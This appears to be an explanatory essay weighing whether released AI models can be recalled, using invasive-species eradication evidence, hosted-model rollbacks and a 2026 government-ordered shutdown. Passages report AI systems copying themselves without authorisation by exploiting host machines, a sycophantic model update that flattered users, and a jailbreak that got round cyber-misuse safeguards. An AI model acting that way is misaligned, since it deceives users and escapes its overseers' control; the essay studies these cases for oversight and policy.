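# Can AI models be recalled after wide release? The evidence from invasive species eradication

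## What recalling a model and eradicating a species require

Recalling an AI model means taking out of use the copies that people already have. A developer or a government may want to do this when a released model turns out to be dangerous, for instance because it gives attackers real help and no update can fix that. Recalling models is a new practice, but people have tried for more than a century to eradicate invasive species, which are animals and plants that people carried, on purpose or by accident, to places where they did harm. These campaigns have often succeeded on islands and mostly failed across continents. The difference depends largely on how many of the animals a campaign can reach and how fast the rest come back, and both factors also apply to copies of a model file.

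### Weights, copies and derivatives

A trained model consists of its weights, which are numbers set during training, and a fairly short program that combines them with whatever the user types in. Seventy billion weights at two bytes each take up 140 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Anyone with the file and suitable hardware can run the model without anything further from the developer.

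Users reach a hosted model, such as those behind ChatGPT, only through servers that the developer or a contracted partner runs, and the weights stay on those servers. The developer of an open-weight model, such as those in Meta's Llama series, lets the public download the weights.

People who download weights often change them. They train the model a little further on their own data (fine-tuning), average two models into one (merging), or store each number with fewer digits so that the file fits on a smaller machine (quantisation). The result is a derivative model. A recall achieves little if it removes the original file but leaves its derivatives running. In distillation, someone trains another model to imitate the first one's answers. That model has its own weights, so it counts here as a replacement rather than a derivative.

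### Withdrawal and recall, eradication and control

Withdrawing a model stops its further supply. Recalling it means trying to end the use of copies already supplied, and a recall is complete when none are still in use. A developer who takes an open-weight model off a download site has withdrawn it, but anyone who has already downloaded it can still run it. Switching off the servers of a hosted model both withdraws and recalls it, because this ends supply and use together.

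The European Union's AI Act also distinguishes recall from withdrawal. In the European Commission's text of *Article 3*, recall means any measure that aims to return an AI system to its provider, take it out of service or disable its use once deployers have it. Withdrawal means any measure that aims to keep a system in the supply chain from reaching the market. Legislators amended the article in 2026 but did not change either definition, as the marked-up version in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3* shows.

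The legal definition of recall is looser than a biologist would want. It depends on a measure's aim, so a measure that retrieves half the copies is still a recall. It applies to an "AI system", while the Act separately defines a "general-purpose AI model", which other firms can build into many systems. The Act also defines a deployer as anyone using a system except for personal, non-professional purposes. A hobbyist running a downloaded model at home is therefore not a deployer, and such copies are presumably among the hardest to find.

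Many later eradication campaigns start from criteria that Bomford and O'Brien, two scientists at Australia's Bureau of Resource Sciences, published in 1995. *Eradication of Australia's Vertebrate Pests* (Bomford and O'Brien, 2020) defines eradication as permanently removing every wild population from a chosen area through a campaign with a fixed end date. Without an end date, they argue, a campaign is really continuing control, which means killing a share of the population year after year. Containment, which is more modest still, keeps a species from spreading beyond where it already is.

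Eradication is attractive because, unlike control, it ends recurring costs. Staff at Yathong Nature Reserve in New South Wales believed they had removed every resident fox from 20,400 hectares, but their costs continued. The first baiting cost 18,000 Australian dollars, and baiting the edges to keep out young foxes from the surrounding country then cost about 16,000 a year. For an AI model, control would mean takedown notices, filters and prosecutions that keep its use low for as long as somebody keeps paying for them.

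### The list of requirements

Six requirements recur in the literature on eradication.

1. **Reach.** Every animal that can breed, or will be able to, must be vulnerable to at least one of the methods in use.
2. **Speed.** At every density, down to the last few animals, the campaign must remove them faster than the survivors replace them.
3. **No return.** No animals may come in from outside, escape from captivity or arrive with someone who wants them there.
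4. **Detection.** The campaign must be able to find animals when very few are left, or it cannot tell whether it has finished.
5. **Authority and money to the end.** Somebody needs the legal power to act on every property concerned, and funds that last until the final animal is gone.
6. **Public acceptance.** Enough of the public must put up with the killing, the cost and the side effects for the campaign to continue.

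Bomford and O'Brien treat reach, speed and no return as essential, holding that an attempt will fail if any one of them is not met. They class the others as desirable. Landcare Research, a New Zealand institute, uses seven rules and likewise treats three as critical. Bomford and O'Brien also ask whether eradication would pay better than continuing control, which helps decide whether to begin, not whether eradication is possible. The requirements for money and a clear line of authority come from ecologists who reviewed a wider range of campaigns, against insects and marine animals as well as mammals. *Criteria to help evaluate and guide attempts to eradicate terrestrial arthropod pests*, which applies the 1995 criteria to insects and their relatives, similarly calls for "whole-hearted long-term commitment" and warns that even this does not guarantee success.

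Eradication also requires public acceptance, and public opposition has stopped campaigns. When the United States Navy began shooting feral goats from helicopters on San Clemente Island, off California, a group called Give Our Animals Time sued. The navy had to restrict itself to nonlethal methods, which did not work.

### The removal condition

The requirement of speed has an exact form. Suppose a population would multiply by L each year if nobody interfered, and hunters remove a share r of it. Out of N animals, N × L × (1 − r) remain a year later. The population shrinks only when L × (1 − r) is less than 1, which is to say when

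r > 1 − 1/L.

Bomford and O'Brien collect estimates of how fast culled populations grow. Feral pigs increase by 86% a year, so L is 1.86 and hunters must take more than 46% of the pigs every year to reduce their number. The threshold is 43% for feral goats, which increase by 75% a year, 19% for donkeys, which increase by 23%, and 17% for horses, which increase by 20%.

Neither L nor r stays constant as a population shrinks. The survivors have more food and so breed faster, while hunters need longer to find each one. Eradicating goats from Raoul Island in New Zealand took 12 years. Over that time the surviving goats learnt to avoid hunters and dogs, the vegetation grew back, and the goats' birth rate doubled, so hunters had to remove twice the proportion of goats to keep the numbers falling.

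A hypothetical example shows how much the margin above the threshold matters. If a population of 1,000 animals would double every year without hunting, the threshold is 50% removal a year. If hunters remove 40% a year, the population grows to 1,200 after one year and about 6,200 after ten. If they remove 60%, it shrinks by a fifth each year and takes 31 years to drop below one animal. At 90%, that takes five years.

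If ten of the 1,000 live in a gorge that no hunter can enter, r is 0 for those ten. Even if the hunters kill the other 990 in the first year, the ten will keep doubling every year and number 1,280 after seven years. If the gorge is too small to feed that many, the surplus will leave and the hunters can shoot it, but they will have to do so every year indefinitely, which is control rather than eradication.

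Eradication requires every group of animals to shrink, so a high average removal rate is not enough. If each group i starts with Nᵢ animals, would multiply by L each year without removals, and loses a share rᵢ a year, then Nᵢ × [L(1 − rᵢ)]ᵗ of them remain after t years. The total goes to zero only if L(1 − rᵢ) is below 1 for every group. Bomford and O'Brien therefore take from the New Zealand ecologist John Parkes the rule that managers who set out to eradicate a pest and kill 99% of it have failed.

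### What corresponds to what

| Eradication | Recall |
|---|---|
| An individual | One copy of the weights, original or derivative |
| Reproduction | Copying: a download, an upload, a backup |
| Habitat | Hardware that can store the file or run it |
| Animals in captivity | Copies on the servers of the developer and its partners |
| Killing or trapping | Deleting a copy, or disabling its use |
| Return from outside | A new upload from a copy that survived elsewhere |

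An unused copy of a model on a disk is more like a dormant seed than a goat, because it does nothing now but can start again whenever someone loads it.

The comparison is imperfect because goats breed whatever the law is, whereas a file multiplies only when someone decides to copy it. This difference can help or hinder a recall. It helps because a court or a download site can lower L. If copying stopped altogether, L would be 1 and the threshold 0, and any steady removal that applied to all the copies would reduce their number. But people can also copy a file specifically to defeat a recall. Bomford and O'Brien report a belief that recreational hunters similarly undermined goat control in Australia by releasing goats to shoot.

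Researchers disagree about how long people will do all the copying. The evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels argued in 2026 that AI systems able to replicate and vary could start to evolve outside human control. The philosopher Maarten Boudry replied that such systems are domesticated, not feral, and that the danger is further off than they think. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, cite experiments in which AI systems replicated themselves without explicit prompting, and others in which they copied themselves without authorisation by exploiting weaknesses in the host machine. They concede that this is not yet a result of evolution, but it matters for recall because no law addressed to people can lower the L of a model that copies itself. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*,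 find the biologists' distinction between human-controlled "breeder" settings and open "ecosystem" settings useful, but want measurable thresholds before regulators act on it. The models that people download today still usually spread because people copy them.

Stored copies of a model do not age or need mates. An animal population that hunters cannot reach still loses its old members, and a very small one may die out unaided because its members fail to find mates. Disks do fail and owners do delete files, but nobody can plan a recall around those losses. One surviving file can also restore the whole population of copies, and quickly, since L for a file depends on how many people want it and how fast their connections are. The closest biological equivalent is a species in which a single fertile pair may be enough for a recovery.

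A model file can also travel any distance with almost no effort, which may be the worst of the differences. Bomford and O'Brien report the ecologist Michael Usher's comparison of British eradication campaigns. Muskrats and coypus (large South American rodents) breed fast but spread slowly, and campaigns eradicated both. Mink breed much more slowly but travel much further, and the campaign against them failed. On that evidence, dispersal mattered more than breeding, and an open-weight model is extreme in both respects.

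Finally, owners want to keep the model. Most downloaded it because it is useful, and they will resent losing it. People rarely want to keep wild rats, but they do value some other pests. Australia exports the meat of feral pigs, and hunters use rabbits for fur and food. Open-weight models resemble feral cats, which Bomford and O'Brien think are probably impossible to eradicate from any region where people keep cats as pets.

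### Earlier comparisons

Others have already compared AI to invasive species, including Sean McDonald in "AI is an Invasive Species" (December 2024) and P A Martin Börjesson in "AI as an Invasive Species" (April 2025). *Python Hunting*, a longer law article by Stone and Stone (2025), cites both essays in a footnote and compares the Burmese pythons of the Florida Everglades with robots that their owners have abandoned. Pet owners and breeders probably released the first snakes, and nobody had tagged or sterilised them or set money aside for catching them. Stone and Stone would therefore require each risky robot to carry a tag and its owner to pay a licence fee large enough to reward whoever eventually captures it. They also note that robots, unlike animals, may never die of natural causes. Their proposal is harder to apply to AI models, because a hunter can't see a file or carry it off as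 he could a robot, and someone can remove the file's tag by editing it.

Writers on software refer to the cane toad, which growers brought to Australia to eat beetles, more often than to the python. In *Invading Australia*, Sourbut concludes from the toad and other introduced species that rollback is very hard once something replicates on its own, and warns against letting AI replicate even semi-autonomously. DiscoPosse's blog post *Beware of the AI Cane Toads* (2026) is closer to the case of model weights, because it compares the toads to model versions that people fine-tune in private, merge and distil. It uses the comparison to warn about putting too many constraints on models, and gives no evidence on removal.

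Other work borrows from biology but doesn't discuss eradication. The abstract of Müller and colleagues' paper, reprinted by The Living Library, proposes controlling replication and treating model variants as genetic material. The comparison to an invasive species came from the press, in TechRadar's headline *Experts warn 'evolving AI is like an invasive species'*. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) supports Boudry's position but agrees that the debate on AI risk needs more evolutionary thinking. *The Ecology of AI Risk*, by Geist, Meyer and colleagues (2026), derives three indicators of risk from models of populations and ecosystems.

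### The argument from eradication to recall

Laid out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. A complete recall requires for copies what eradication requires for individuals: none left in use, and none coming back.
2. Reach, speed and no return are requirements of arithmetic more than of biology, so they hold for anything that multiplies, whoever does the multiplying.
3. The developer of a hosted model and its partners hold every copy, and can meet all three.
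4. Once strangers have downloaded an open-weight model, some copies sit where no authority can find or disable them, and for those copies r is 0.
5. A single such copy is enough to restore the model, as it was or as a derivative.
6. Before release, and for a short time after it, copies are few and their holders known, so the requirements are still within reach.

If all of this holds, developers can recall hosted models completely, but open-weight models only early on. After that, only withdrawal and control are possible.

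The arithmetic is reasonably safe, but the factual claims about who holds the copies could be wrong in either direction. If a thief takes a hosted model's weights, or a partner secretly keeps them, the developer cannot reach those copies. In the other direction, a recall is complete once no copy is in use, even if some copies still exist. Nobody can inspect every laptop that could run a small model, but a very large model may need equipment that only a limited number of data centres have. An authority might then monitor those data centres instead of searching for hidden files, much as a campaign against goats in dry country can close off the water holes.

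## Island eradications and models run only by their developers

Most successful campaigns against invasive mammals have taken place on islands. The sea keeps the animals in and makes it hard for others to arrive, and a team can measure in advance exactly how much ground it has to cover. If the team also has a method that can reach every animal and kill them faster than the survivors can breed, it can meet all three requirements: reach, speed and no return. Hosted models are similarly confined to the servers of the developer and its partners.

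### A rat operation from bait to final check

In 2001 New Zealand's Department of Conservation removed the Norway rats from Campbell Island, an uninhabited subantarctic island of about 11,300 hectares. Nobody had cleared rats from an island that large before.

The department worked in winter, when rats in cool climates have less food and breed less, as Holmes, Griffiths and colleagues explain in *Factors associated with rodent eradication failure* (2015). Hungry rats are more likely to take bait. Less breeding also helps, because pups in the nest eat no bait, and a litter that started to feed itself after the bait had gone could restart the population. The poison, brodifacoum, stops blood from clotting and takes days to kill, so rats keep eating the pellets because they don't connect them with the illness.

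Helicopters dropped the pellets from slung buckets, and the pilots used satellite navigation to fly parallel lines. If a bucket throws pellets over a strip 80 metres wide and the pilot flies lines 40 metres apart, every point gets bait from two passes, so if the bucket jams on one pass, the other still covers the ground. If each pass lays four kilograms of two-gram pellets per hectare, the two together leave one pellet for every 2.5 square metres, and a rat that never leaves a patch of 1,000 square metres has about 400 pellets within reach. But covering an island the size of Campbell would take some 2,800 kilometres of such lines, and a single gap big enough to hold a breeding pair could make the whole operation fail.

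Nobody could tell straight away whether the Campbell drop had worked. *The global contribution of invasive vertebrate eradication as a key island restoration* (Spatz, Holmes and colleagues, 2022) says that confirming a rodent eradication takes up to two years, because searchers have to wait for any survivors to breed to detectable numbers. A team returned to Campbell with trained dogs in 2003 and found no rats, and the department declared the island clear.

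### How often island campaigns succeed

Spatz and colleagues analysed a global database of attempts to eradicate mammals, birds, reptiles and amphibians from whole islands between 1872 and 2019. Of its 2,166 records, 1,550 attempts on 998 islands met their standards for data quality and definition. Excluding 167 successes later undone by reinvasion, 1,227 attempts had ended in clear success or failure, and 1,081 of those (88%) had succeeded. The success rate was 82% on inhabited islands, which implies just under 90% on uninhabited ones.

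| Animals | Successes | Failures | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stoats, weasels, mink and mongooses | 49 | 2 | 96% |
| Pigs | 24 | 2 | 92% |
| Goats and other hoofed animals, except pigs | 150 | 13 | 92% |
| Rabbits and hares | 74 | 7 | 91% |
| Dogs and foxes | 59 | 7 | 89% |
| Rats | 545 | 74 | 88% |
| Cats | 80 | 12 | 87% |
| Flying birds | 14 | 3 | 82% |
| Flightless birds | 8 | 2 | 80% |
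| Mice | 51 | 19 | 73% |

Of the 80 successful eradications of cats, 29 were on islands where people live, even though Bomford and O'Brien doubted that feral cats could be eradicated near pet owners. An island's closed boundary seems to make up for much of the difficulty of removing the animal itself. Eradication can still be slow, as in Japan, which took more than two decades to clear mongooses from the island of Amami.

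Conservation agencies tend to choose islands where they expect to succeed, so the 88% success rate is not the chance of success on an island picked at random. Half of the islands that teams cleared of rats were no bigger than about 10 hectares. Eight countries, led by New Zealand, carried out 80% of all the attempts, so experienced teams ran many of them. Spatz and colleagues estimate that over 80% of the world's archipelagos have invasive rodents, and most of those islands have never had a campaign. In a wider comparison of campaigns, an island location alone did not predict success.

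Failures are also less likely than successes to be published. If Spatz and colleagues missed as many failures as they counted, the true success rate would be 79%. They count an attempt as a failure only if the team completed it and animals survived, so abandoned campaigns don't lower the rate. They expect these biases to be small and the overall rate to be sound. Even 79% would be high for a task that fails if 1% of the animals survive.

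### Failures on well-chosen islands

Henderson Island, in the Pitcairn group in the South Pacific, looked like a good candidate for rat eradication because it is remote and uninhabited, and its only rodent was the Pacific rat. Hermit crabs also eat bait, so researchers measured beforehand how much the crabs would take. The Royal Society for the Protection of Birds, a British charity, had the whole island baited from the air in August 2011. Somebody saw a rat the following March, and the population went on to recover. Geneticists compared rat tissue from before and after the drop, ruled out a new arrival, and estimated that 60 to 80 of the tens of thousands of rats had survived.

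The same charity and the government of Tristan da Cunha tried to remove mice from Gough Island, in the South Atlantic, in the winter of 2021. The mice there eat albatross chicks alive. Helicopters spread bait over all 65 square kilometres of the island, but in December a trail camera filmed a mouse.

To find out why rat eradications fail, Holmes and colleagues collected detailed records of 216 attempts to poison rats on islands, 31 of which had failed. They were mainly interested in the tropics, where 81% of rat eradications succeed, compared with 92% elsewhere. They used random forests, a statistical method that builds thousands of decision trees on random parts of the data and ranks each factor by how well it separates failures from successes. Attempts failed more often on islands with a mean annual temperature above 24°C, an area above 35 square kilometres, farming, coconut palms or land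 crabs.

A rat with no resistance to the poison can still survive for any of these reasons. Where it is warm all year, rats always have food and may breed in any month, so baiting can't be timed for a season when food is scarce. Crops and coconuts give them food they prefer to bait. Some rats nest and feed in the crowns of palms and may never come down to pellets on the ground. Hermit crabs swarm over bait and block the entrances of bait stations, and burrowing crabs carry pellets off and store them. The poison does the crabs little harm.

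These are correlations in a small set of failures, and Holmes and colleagues could not test how the factors combine. For bait scattered by hand, their model misclassified more than half of the operations. They also found no link between failure and the mere presence of people. That is hard to reconcile with the lower success rate on inhabited islands across all species, unless farms help rats survive more than houses do. Hot weather and coconuts can't explain the failure to eradicate mice on Gough, which is cold. Mice tolerate this type of poison better than rats do, and they range over less ground, so they can survive in a smaller gap in the bait.

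Success also depends on how a team spreads the bait. Drops from the air succeeded in 96% of cases, scattering by hand in 87% and bait stations in 83%. Holmes and colleagues suggest that ground work is harder to scale up because a large island needs many staff, and any one of them can leave a gap. An air drop relies on only a few pilots. Teams using bait stations also failed more often when they stopped because signs of rats had become scarce.

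### A hosted model as an island population

The advantage of a small crew is even greater with a hosted model. When someone sends a message to ChatGPT, software passes it to one of many machines that have the weights loaded. To remove a model, the operator's staff stop sending it messages and load something else on the machines. They already know where the copies are, because they need a list of them to run the service.

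Under the removal condition from the previous section, the operator can bring r to 1 within hours for every copy it controls. It also decides whether anyone makes new copies, so L hardly matters. Most of the reasons rats survive eradication on tropical islands, such as other animals eating the bait or rats refusing it, have no counterpart in a data centre. Gaps in coverage can occur in both, because the operator's list may omit a machine, such as a test server that an engineer set up and forgot.

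#### The GPT-4o update, April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the dates of the company's rollback. On Thursday 24 April the company began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model most ChatGPT users got by default, and finished on Friday. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the staff were sure something was wrong. Late that night, to reduce the harm, they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a user's message. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they were trying to keep the service stable.

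OpenAI therefore removed the update about two days after recognising the problem and about four days after completing the release. The company had 500 million active users at the time. Free users got the old version back before paying users, according to a post by its chief executive, Sam Altman, reproduced in Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*.

Detection was slower than removal. Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model was slightly "off", but it had done well in automated tests and in a trial with a small number of users, and the company went ahead. None of its pre-release tests measured sycophancy. Counted from the testers' doubts, the recall took longer than two days, and the company spent the extra time deciding which evidence to believe.

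#### Claude Fable 5, June 2026

In the more recent case, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026. It had the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which only a few partners could use, but with much stronger safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. On Thursday night, Amazon told US officials that its researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting the model that got round those safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that officials spent hours the next day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 1 p.m., according to a source at the company, the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down.

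Anthropic received the formal order at 5:21 p.m., according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. Users had lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m., less than five hours later. That was roughly a day after Amazon's warning, and most of that day was spent on argument.

Anthropic obeyed the order but objected to recalling a model that it said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. It argued that the jailbreak was narrow and that other public models could find the same software flaws. Katie Moussouris, who heads the security firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report and also thought the government had overreacted. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access when it first heard of it. The dispute was about whether Anthropic should switch the model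 off, and nobody doubted that it could.

The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). It could do so because it still had the weights, whereas nobody can bring back a poisoned population after finding that the poisoning was a mistake. An operator that can undo a recall in a day can therefore justify acting on weaker evidence than a team eradicating rats needs, although the interruption still harms its customers.

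Both cases were fairly easy. OpenAI could restore the previous version of the same model, so nobody lost the service. Fable had been on sale for three days, and Anthropic's other models kept running. Neither company had to switch off a model that hospitals or banks had relied on for a year. But users fiercely resisted when OpenAI later tried to retire GPT-4o altogether.

### From limits on users to full shutdown

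Long before these cases, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) described in *Deployment corrections* what a developer could do about a model that proved dangerous after release. They borrowed from how cybersecurity teams handle incidents: prepare, monitor, act, then repair the system and learn from what happened. They define a deployment correction as any restriction the developer imposes on a model already in service, and distinguish five kinds.

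| Correction | Examples |
|---|---|
| Limits on users | Blocking particular people, or admitting only those on an approved list |
| Limits on frequency | Capping the number of prompts per hour, or of users or applications |
| Limits on capability | Filtering dangerous outputs, shortening the text the model can handle at once, ending customers' fine-tuning |
| Limits on use | Banning high-stakes applications, cutting off web browsing and other tools |
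| Shutdown | Taking the model off the market, cutting the power, destroying the files, forbidding re-release until an independent review |

Developers can combine these measures. In one of the paper's invented scenarios, a company raises the number of prompts it allows per hour, and people use the extra capacity to run automated agents that spread propaganda and steal trade secrets. The company restores the old limit for everyone except customers such as the emergency services. Other customers keep access to the model, but the agents can no longer run for long without stopping.

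The Fable case involved several of the options in the table. The order limited who could use the model, barring only foreign nationals, including those on Anthropic's own staff. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so to comply it had to take the model off the market for everyone. In late June the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos again, which amounts to an approved list. When Fable came back, it had a new filter that blocked the reported jailbreak in over 99% of attempts. A developer that wants to use the milder options must therefore build the systems for them beforehand, including a way to identify its users if it wants to limit access.

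For models in the last row, taking the model off the market is enough for a complete recall, but only destroying its files protects against a later theft or a change of mind. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic announced that it had destroyed any files.

O'Brien and colleagues also worried that companies would become less willing to shut models down. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours in 2016 because it had begun posting abusive messages, and Meta withdrew Galactica, a model for scientific writing, after three days in 2022 because it produced false information. Few other products depended on either model at the time. Once a model is part of many other companies' software, shutting it down breaks that software, drives customers to competitors and in some industries could lead to deaths. O'Brien and colleagues recommended that developers provide for deployment corrections in their contracts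 and agree on a fallback with customers with critical uses, such as an older model, ordinary software or human staff.

The scheme excludes open-weight models because a developer can't enforce restrictions on a file that other people hold. The same limit applies to a hosted model once a copy leaves the developer's control.

### Copies outside the developer's control

Cloud companies hold the most obvious of these copies. Amazon's cloud business, AWS (2026), offered Fable 5 from the day of its release, and Google and Microsoft offered it too, so Anthropic had to ask others to act. At 9:26 p.m. Washington time, about four hours after the order, AWS posted a notice that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access to both models for all users in all regions, preserved in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026). So a recall can cover a partner's servers on the same evening, at least when the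 partner is willing. Amazon had raised the alarm itself, so this is weak evidence about a reluctant partner, or one in a country whose government wants the model to stay available.

Contracts can help with that. When AWS (2026) began offering a later model, Fable 5.1, in its US government cloud in September, it told customers that Anthropic's additional policies on data retention, safety review and access would apply on every platform carrying the model. O'Brien and colleagues advise developers to take particular care with partners that can access the weights, and to include those partners in emergency plans. Eradication teams face a similar problem when they need landowners to let hunters in, but a model's developer has only a handful of such partners and chose them itself.

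Theft is worse because no contract binds a thief. O'Brien and colleagues classify copying weights out of a company's systems as irreversible, and suggest that automatic defences should respond to it because people may be too slow. They also describe a hypothetical case in which someone leaks the weights of one company's model, and users of the leaked copy learn to defeat the safeguards on a second company's hosted model. The second company shuts its model down within the day. Nobody can shut down the leaked model, so the second company trains its own defences against it.

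A smaller leak of this sort happened in January 2024, when a quantised copy of a model by the French developer Mistral appeared on Hugging Face, a site where people share models. Mistral had not published the weights, and its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked them. The model was then no longer like an island population, because Mistral controlled its own servers but not the copies that strangers had downloaded.

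The effect of a shutdown therefore depends on whether an intruder has the weights or only access to the model. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, reports that concern about unauthorised Chinese access also lay behind the order against Fable. The shutdown would have cut off anyone using the model under a false name through Anthropic's or a partner's servers, along with everybody else, but it would not have affected anyone who had taken the weights.

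The last exception is distillation, which can happen without a partner or a thief. Anyone who can use a hosted model can save its answers and train another model on them. Switching off the servers stops new answers, but it doesn't remove the saved ones or any model trained on them. The recall of the original is still complete, but it may achieve little if the new model has learnt the ability that made the original dangerous. How much the new model learns depends partly on how many answers its makers could collect, and so on how long the original was available and how many prompts an hour its developer allowed. Fable was on the market for three days, which gave them little time. They would have more than a hundred times as long with a model that stayed available for a year.

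## Failed mainland campaigns and models that anyone can download

On a mainland, no sea stops animals from walking, flying or being carried into a treated area from the untreated land next door. That land may have thousands of owners, some of whom won't let a team onto it. A model is similarly hard to contain once its developer has put the weights on a public site. Two big campaigns on the American mainland, against the fire ant and the gypsy moth, failed for different reasons. But other campaigns have cleared coypus, a malaria mosquito and a cotton pest from large areas that no sea enclosed, so the lack of a sea barrier can't fully explain the failures.

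### Fire ants in the southern United States

The red imported fire ant reached the port of Mobile, Alabama, from South America in the 1930s. Nurseries then carried it across the Southeast in the soil of plants they shipped. The ant builds mounds in fields and stings anyone who disturbs them. Alabama and Mississippi ran small programmes against imported fire ants and gave up. In 1957 Congress voted to set up a joint federal and state campaign.

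The campaign began by spreading long-lasting insecticides over the ground. In 1962 it switched to mirex, a slow poison mixed into food. Worker ants carry such a bait home and share it, so the poison has to leave them alive long enough to feed the queen. According to Williams's *The Development of Toxic Baits* (1983), government scientists considered a poison suitable if it killed fewer than 15% of the workers in the first day and more than 85% within two weeks. They tested 7,110 substances between 1958 and 1981, and only two reached the market as fire ant baits.

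By 1978 the campaign had treated more than 57 million hectares with mirex. That total presumably counts some land several times, because the magazine Nautilus puts the area covered by an 11-year mirex campaign at 200,000 square kilometres (20 million hectares). The campaign, which the biologist E. O. Wilson called the "Vietnam of entomology", cost close to $200 million, and the ants nearly doubled their range.

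The campaign failed to reach every colony. According to eXtension's *Imported Fire Ant History*, a young colony that isn't foraging may never touch bait on the surface, and searchers are unlikely to find every mound in an area. Pesticide labels also prohibit treating some land. Ants from untreated land then recolonize the rest, so the campaign also failed to prevent return. In one of Williams's trials in Florida, a newer bait stopped every colony on the test plots from raising young workers within six weeks, but new colonies had moved in by September, five months after treatment.

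These accounts show roughly how fast a campaign would have had to kill the ants. In field trials, mirex cut their numbers by about 90% over six months. eXtension warns that if an owner stops treating an area, it may have more ants within a year or two than it had at the start. If the ants recover from a tenth of their original number in two years, they multiply about 3.2 times a year, and by the removal condition a campaign must kill more than 68% of them each year to shrink the population. If they recover in one year, the threshold is 90%, about what the best bait achieved where planes could drop it. Where planes couldn't drop it, the removal rate was close to zero. Some of the recovery comes from queens flying in, so the survivors breed more slowly than these figures imply, but a campaign has to outpace both the breeding and the new arrivals.

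The programme was already failing before the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) cancelled mirex's registration in 1978, though supporters could argue that the agency stopped it too soon. The EPA acted after studies suggested that the poison might cause cancer, lasted in the environment and harmed estuary animals. In the mid-1970s, it had already told the U.S. Congress that the ants had spread widely despite an intensive programme. The agency was defending its own restrictions on mirex, but later maps support its account. The University of Tennessee now puts the infested area at more than 367 million acres, or nearly 150 million hectares.

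### Gypsy moths in Massachusetts

The gypsy moth campaign started with far better odds. In 1868 or 1869, Étienne Trouvelot, who was experimenting with moths that might produce silk, received gypsy moth eggs from France at his home in Medford, near Boston. Some of the insects he raised from them escaped from his backyard, as the State of Connecticut's *A Brief History of the Spongy Moth* recounts ("spongy moth" is the species' new official name). The caterpillars strip trees bare. In 1890 Massachusetts set up a commission to "secure the extermination" of the moth, according to the text of the law in the Massachusetts Department of Conservation and Recreation's chronology.

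The infested area was then about 1,000 square kilometres, much smaller than the fire ant's range in 1957. Over ten years the state spent nearly $1.2 million. It hired men to climb trees and search for egg masses, and sprayed poison into the canopy. By 1900 the moths were so scarce that the legislature stopped funding the work. By 1905 the caterpillars were back in "alarming proportions", according to an old guide quoted in the Daily Hampshire Gazette's *Gypsy moth caterpillars once again wreak havoc in western Massachusetts*. They had also turned up well outside their former range.

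The missing requirement was funding that lasted until eradication was complete. Bomford and O'Brien class funding as desirable rather than essential, but here the lack of it undid ten years of work. The moths recovered in roughly the time we would expect. If the commission had killed 99% of them and the survivors tripled every year, the population would have recovered completely in a little over four years.

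Nobody can be sure that a few more years of funding would have completed the eradication. Ken Gooch, who runs the state's forest health programme, thinks the early exterminators eventually learnt that eradication was "not going to happen". Egg masses high in a tree are easy to miss, and the synthetic scent lures that entomologists now use to find a few scattered males came decades later. The commission may therefore also have been failing to detect the insects that remained. A recall office could easily repeat the legislature's mistake, because copies of a withdrawn model will remain on disks long after they disappear from search results, which are all that the person setting the budget sees.

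### Three mainland successes

#### Coypus in eastern England

Fur farmers brought coypus to England in about 1929. Some escaped and settled in the wetlands of East Anglia, where they ate crops and burrowed into the banks of waterways. By the early 1960s there may have been 200,000. Simon Baker, a biologist who spent 14 years at the government's coypu laboratory, describes the two campaigns against them in WISEArchive's *A life with introduced animals*.

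The first campaign, which began in 1962, failed. Trappers started at the thinly populated edge and worked inwards in rings. Meanwhile the coypus in the best marshes, at the centre, kept breeding, and their young moved into the land the trappers had just cleared. The coldest winter for 200 years then killed perhaps 90% of the population, and people gave the trappers much of the credit. A few years later the campaign ended with some coypus still alive, and a run of mild winters let their numbers recover.

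Before the second campaign, the laboratory worked out how many trappers it would take. Its staff dissected carcasses to learn how fast coypus bred, and modelled what 15, 30 or 45 trappers would achieve in different weather. They also trapped a 30-kilometre stretch of the River Yare, including reed beds where people thought eradication was impossible, until nearly every coypu they caught had probably come in from outside.

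The second campaign began in 1981 with 24 trappers. Managers divided East Anglia into nine regions and sent most trappers to the regions where a day's trapping had caught the most coypus in the previous quarter. Numbers therefore fell at a similar rate everywhere, and no region was left to restock the others. Traps on floating rafts caught 50% more than traps on land. Baker (2013), in *The Eradication of Coypus from Britain*, puts the population at about 6,000 adults in 1981 and close to zero by the spring of 1987. The campaign killed 34,000 coypus, most of which must have been born after it started.

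Trappers would lose their jobs once they caught the last coypu, so the organisers also offered them a bonus of three years' pay for finishing within six years. The bonus shrank with each day after that until the tenth year. The agriculture minister told Parliament that the government had set aside money for trapping until 1991 but could end it in January 1989 (Hansard, 1989).

Luck and biology also helped. The 1980s had more cold winters than usual. Coypus are large animals that rarely go far from water and readily enter cage traps. The fur farms had closed long before, and few people wanted to keep coypus.

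#### A malaria mosquito in Brazil

*Anopheles gambiae*, an African mosquito that spreads malaria, had crossed from Dakar to the Brazilian port of Natal by 1930, probably on a mail plane or a fast French ship. An entomologist from the Rockefeller Foundation, an American charity, found its larvae almost at once. His colleagues helped the government clear it from Natal, but work stopped in 1932 because nobody would pay for a wider campaign. By then the wind had carried the mosquito about 185 kilometres up the coast.

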